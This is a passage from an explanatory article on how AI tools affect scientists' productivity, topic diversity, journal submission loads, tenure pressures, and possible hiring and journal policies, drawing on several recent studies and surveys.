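| Expected time before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| Range of topics in equal samples of papers | 4.63% smaller | |
| Citations between papers that build on the same work | 22% less frequent | |

The study treated the last author of a paper as the project's leader.

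The threefold difference in output is probably much larger than the effect of AI. In the career analysis, one AI paper was enough to make someone an AI scientist, and people who publish a lot have more chances to write one. Suppose AI had no effect on output and every paper had a 0.75% chance of using it. Someone with 3 papers would have about a 2% chance of having at least one AI paper, while for someone with 30 papers it would be

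$$1 - 0.9925^{30} \approx 20\%$$

If equal numbers of scientists had 3 and 30 papers, the AI users would average about 27 papers and the others about 15. AI users would seem 1.8 times as productive even though AI had no effect on their output.

Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers were similar, and AI users still did better. They take this as evidence that AI itself helps, but acknowledge that they couldn't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition, funding or access to data.

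Most of the study period also predates chatbots. The most common AI methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which researchers typically use to classify data or images. Like other counts based on publications, the study misses most everyday chatbot use. It found similar patterns from 2023 on, but the career analysis left out scientists who were still publishing after 2022. The faster route to leadership is therefore not evidence of how chatbots or coding agents affect careers.

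### Output since ChatGPT

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied the effects of chatbots more directly, using 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They dated each author's adoption from the first abstract that looked AI-written, then compared the author's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

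Adopting AI was associated with a rise in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The rise was 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This supports the idea that AI helps researchers most when they find it hard to write in English.

Following the same authors over time controls for lasting differences between them, such as talent, but not for timing. The detector could identify AI use only when someone posted a paper, so it was more likely to identify users during productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But some supposed non-users must have used AI and edited the text heavily, which would make the estimated effect too small.

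The study also found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may start relying more on an author's reputation or university, which could hurt the non-native speakers whom AI had helped.

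Anthropic compared social scientists who use coding agents with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Over six months, the agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers, or roughly half a paper more each. They also started about 10% more empirical projects and submitted more grant proposals, but they didn't submit or resubmit more papers to journals.

These papers may not have reached journals yet, since most people had only recently started using agents. Agents may also be better at starting projects than at finishing them, or their early users may already have been more productive. But in fields such as economics, where candidates apply for jobs with unpublished papers, extra working papers could help a career well before a journal accepts them.

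Anthropic also asked respondents to rate AI's effects from 1 to 10. For the effect on researchers' ability to write publishable papers, 88% gave a score above 5. Seventy percent were more optimistic about this effect than about AI's effect on the social sciences.

This would make sense if many researchers saw themselves in a race like the postdocs'. However, the two scales measured different things. One ran from "less productive" to "more productive", and the other from "worse" to "better". Someone who answered 9 and 7 belongs to the 70% but expects AI to help in both respects.

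### Is science getting narrower?

If adopters concentrate on the same topics, science as a whole could suffer even while their careers improve. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field. They used a language model to place each paper in an abstract space, with similar papers close together, and defined the range as the distance from the centre of a sample to its farthest paper. This range was typically 4.63% smaller for AI papers.

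The abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the measurement compares two kinds of paper, not science before and after AI. Since fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, the range of science as a whole is very unlikely to have shrunk by 5%. The measure also depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample.

Hao and colleagues also measured "engagement" through citations, so its fall doesn't show that scientists talk to each other less. If ten papers cite the same earlier work, 45 pairs of them could cite each other. The study found 22% fewer of these possible links when the earlier work used AI. This suggests that researchers built on a popular paper without taking much notice of each other. Yet the papers that cited an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited other work.

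The study's best explanation for the concentration is that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. That could narrow science if researchers abandon questions with little data, but AI can also supply missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one.

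There is little sign so far that language models have narrowed the range of topics studied in whole fields. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and had slowed slightly. An apparent drop in the health and life sciences came mostly from standard passages, such as licence notices, that made papers look more alike. These averages could hide narrowing among heavy AI users, but they are evidence against a large effect on science overall.

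### More papers for the same referees

The evidence of a burden on journals is stronger. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* reports that submissions to *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, while the quality of the writing fell. Someone had to read the additional papers, even though the editors rejected most of them, many at the first screening.

The public administration journal JPART received 45 to 50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026 (JPART, 2026). Its editors largely blame generative AI, which has made papers easier to write but not to evaluate. The agent users in Anthropic's survey weren't submitting more papers than their colleagues. The editors could still be right, because many of those colleagues used chatbots and journals receive papers from far more people than the survey covered.

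Overloaded referees could make the race worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and referees who choose between assessing papers carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. When acceptable-looking papers become easier to produce, referees have more to read and take more shortcuts. This makes such papers even more rewarding to write, so authors can keep succeeding while the scientific value of accepted work falls. The model describes this danger but doesn't estimate how common it is.

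### Before and after tenure

Falling behind can end an untenured researcher's career, but for a tenured professor it may mean a smaller pay rise. If the professor values the prize at 20 points instead of 100, the competitive gain from adopting is only 6 points. That is less than the 10 points lost by adopting, so the professor can act on a reservation without ending up worse off.

Requarth argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026) that researchers facing a tenure review have one chance to prove themselves, so they choose safe projects that will yield papers. Lamar Pierce, editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, told WashU that it was hard to blame junior scholars for pursuing "more instead of better" when institutions reward it.

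Adopting AI tools may also be riskier for junior researchers, because it could harm their training and a tenure case that rests on a few papers. Some may therefore hold back despite the pressure.

Tenured professors still face pressure to adopt AI tools because they need grants, and Requarth puts the success rate for UKRI grants at around 19%. *The Human Element in Social Science Research* also lists pay rises and the need to support graduate students as sources of pressure. A professor with a secure job may encourage students to use an AI agent because they will have to compete with people who do.

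AI might also reduce the number of junior posts. In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers averaged 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The gap was much smaller for established authors, with 3.58 on AI papers and 4.01 on others. If AI replaces junior researchers' work, competition among those who remain could get tougher. But computational projects may simply need fewer people than laboratory experiments do.

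### What hiring committees can change

A hiring committee can reduce the pressure to adopt by giving less credit for extra papers. Suppose the postdocs' committee reads only each candidate's three best papers, and the agent now raises the user's chance of being hired by 5 percentage points instead of 30. This competitive gain is smaller than the 10-point downside of adopting, so neither postdoc adopts just to keep up. Both would still use an agent whose direct benefits outweighed its downside.

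A working group in theoretical computer science has proposed limiting each applicant to three works and adding "chalk talks" in which candidates explain their research at a blackboard. Pierce also wants universities to judge a scholar's best few contributions, though he points out that this takes longer than counting papers and is more subjective. Many public universities count papers because they worry about biased judgments.

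Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, modelled how interviews and paper counts interact. Applicants choose between studying their field deeply and using AI to produce papers without understanding it. An interview catches those without understanding with probability *τ*. If recruiters hire productive applicants who pass, deep study pays for the strongest applicants when

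$$\tau W \ge \delta$$

where *W* is the value of the job and *δ* is the extra cost of deep study. If the job is worth 100 points and deep study costs 20, the interview has to catch at least 20% of those who don't understand their field.

But a better interview achieves nothing if a long publication list is enough to get the job. Recruiters will then hire productive applicants even when they fail the interview, and applicants will have no career reason to study deeply. A poor chalk talk therefore has to be able to rule out a candidate, even one with many publications.

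Even if recruiters value understanding, applicants may not study deeply. When nobody does, recruiters assume that anyone who passes a test of understanding was lucky, so the first applicant to study deeply gains nothing. Pal and Park conclude that departments should jointly commit, in advance, to rewarding understanding.

Their model is too pessimistic in assuming that nobody gains understanding while using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the software engineers who asked AI for explanations scored about as well as those who worked without it. If AI can help people learn, committees should test what candidates understand and not penalise them for using AI.

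### What journals and funders can change

In July 2026, JPART limited each author to three submissions a year, or two if the editors reject both without sending them to referees. Each paper counts towards the limit of every author on it. This gives authors a reason to check their work before submitting it, but it could also harm students, because a professor who has submitted three papers by March can't be a co-author on a student's submission until January. The scheme is a one-year pilot, and the journal allowed one extra paper in 2026.

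If one journal limits submissions, authors may just send their papers elsewhere. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), submissions in early 2026 rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 per quarter a year earlier, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Limits can also be too loose. The preprint site arXiv allows two new submissions a month, which restrains only extremely prolific authors.

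Penalties for careless work do not restrict careful AI use. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

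Rules that are hard to enforce do little to change incentives. Price's *Academic Journals’ AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2026) describes a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, which found that journals' policies hadn't stopped the growth of AI-assisted writing. Authors who don't disclose their AI use run little risk. Still, PolicyViz reports that 91% of policy researchers in the APPAM survey wanted clearer disclosure standards.

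Funders, like hiring committees, could ask applicants for a few of their best results. If AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, funders could also give grants for collecting data on neglected questions, which would make those questions more attractive to researchers who use AI.

Funders could also pay for checking papers that take little effort to produce. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes a future in which submissions remain high but reviewing capacity and formal checks grow with them, so AI expands what researchers can achieve. At present, journals rely largely on volunteer referees, and authors do not pay for the time referees spend on papers that should not have been submitted.
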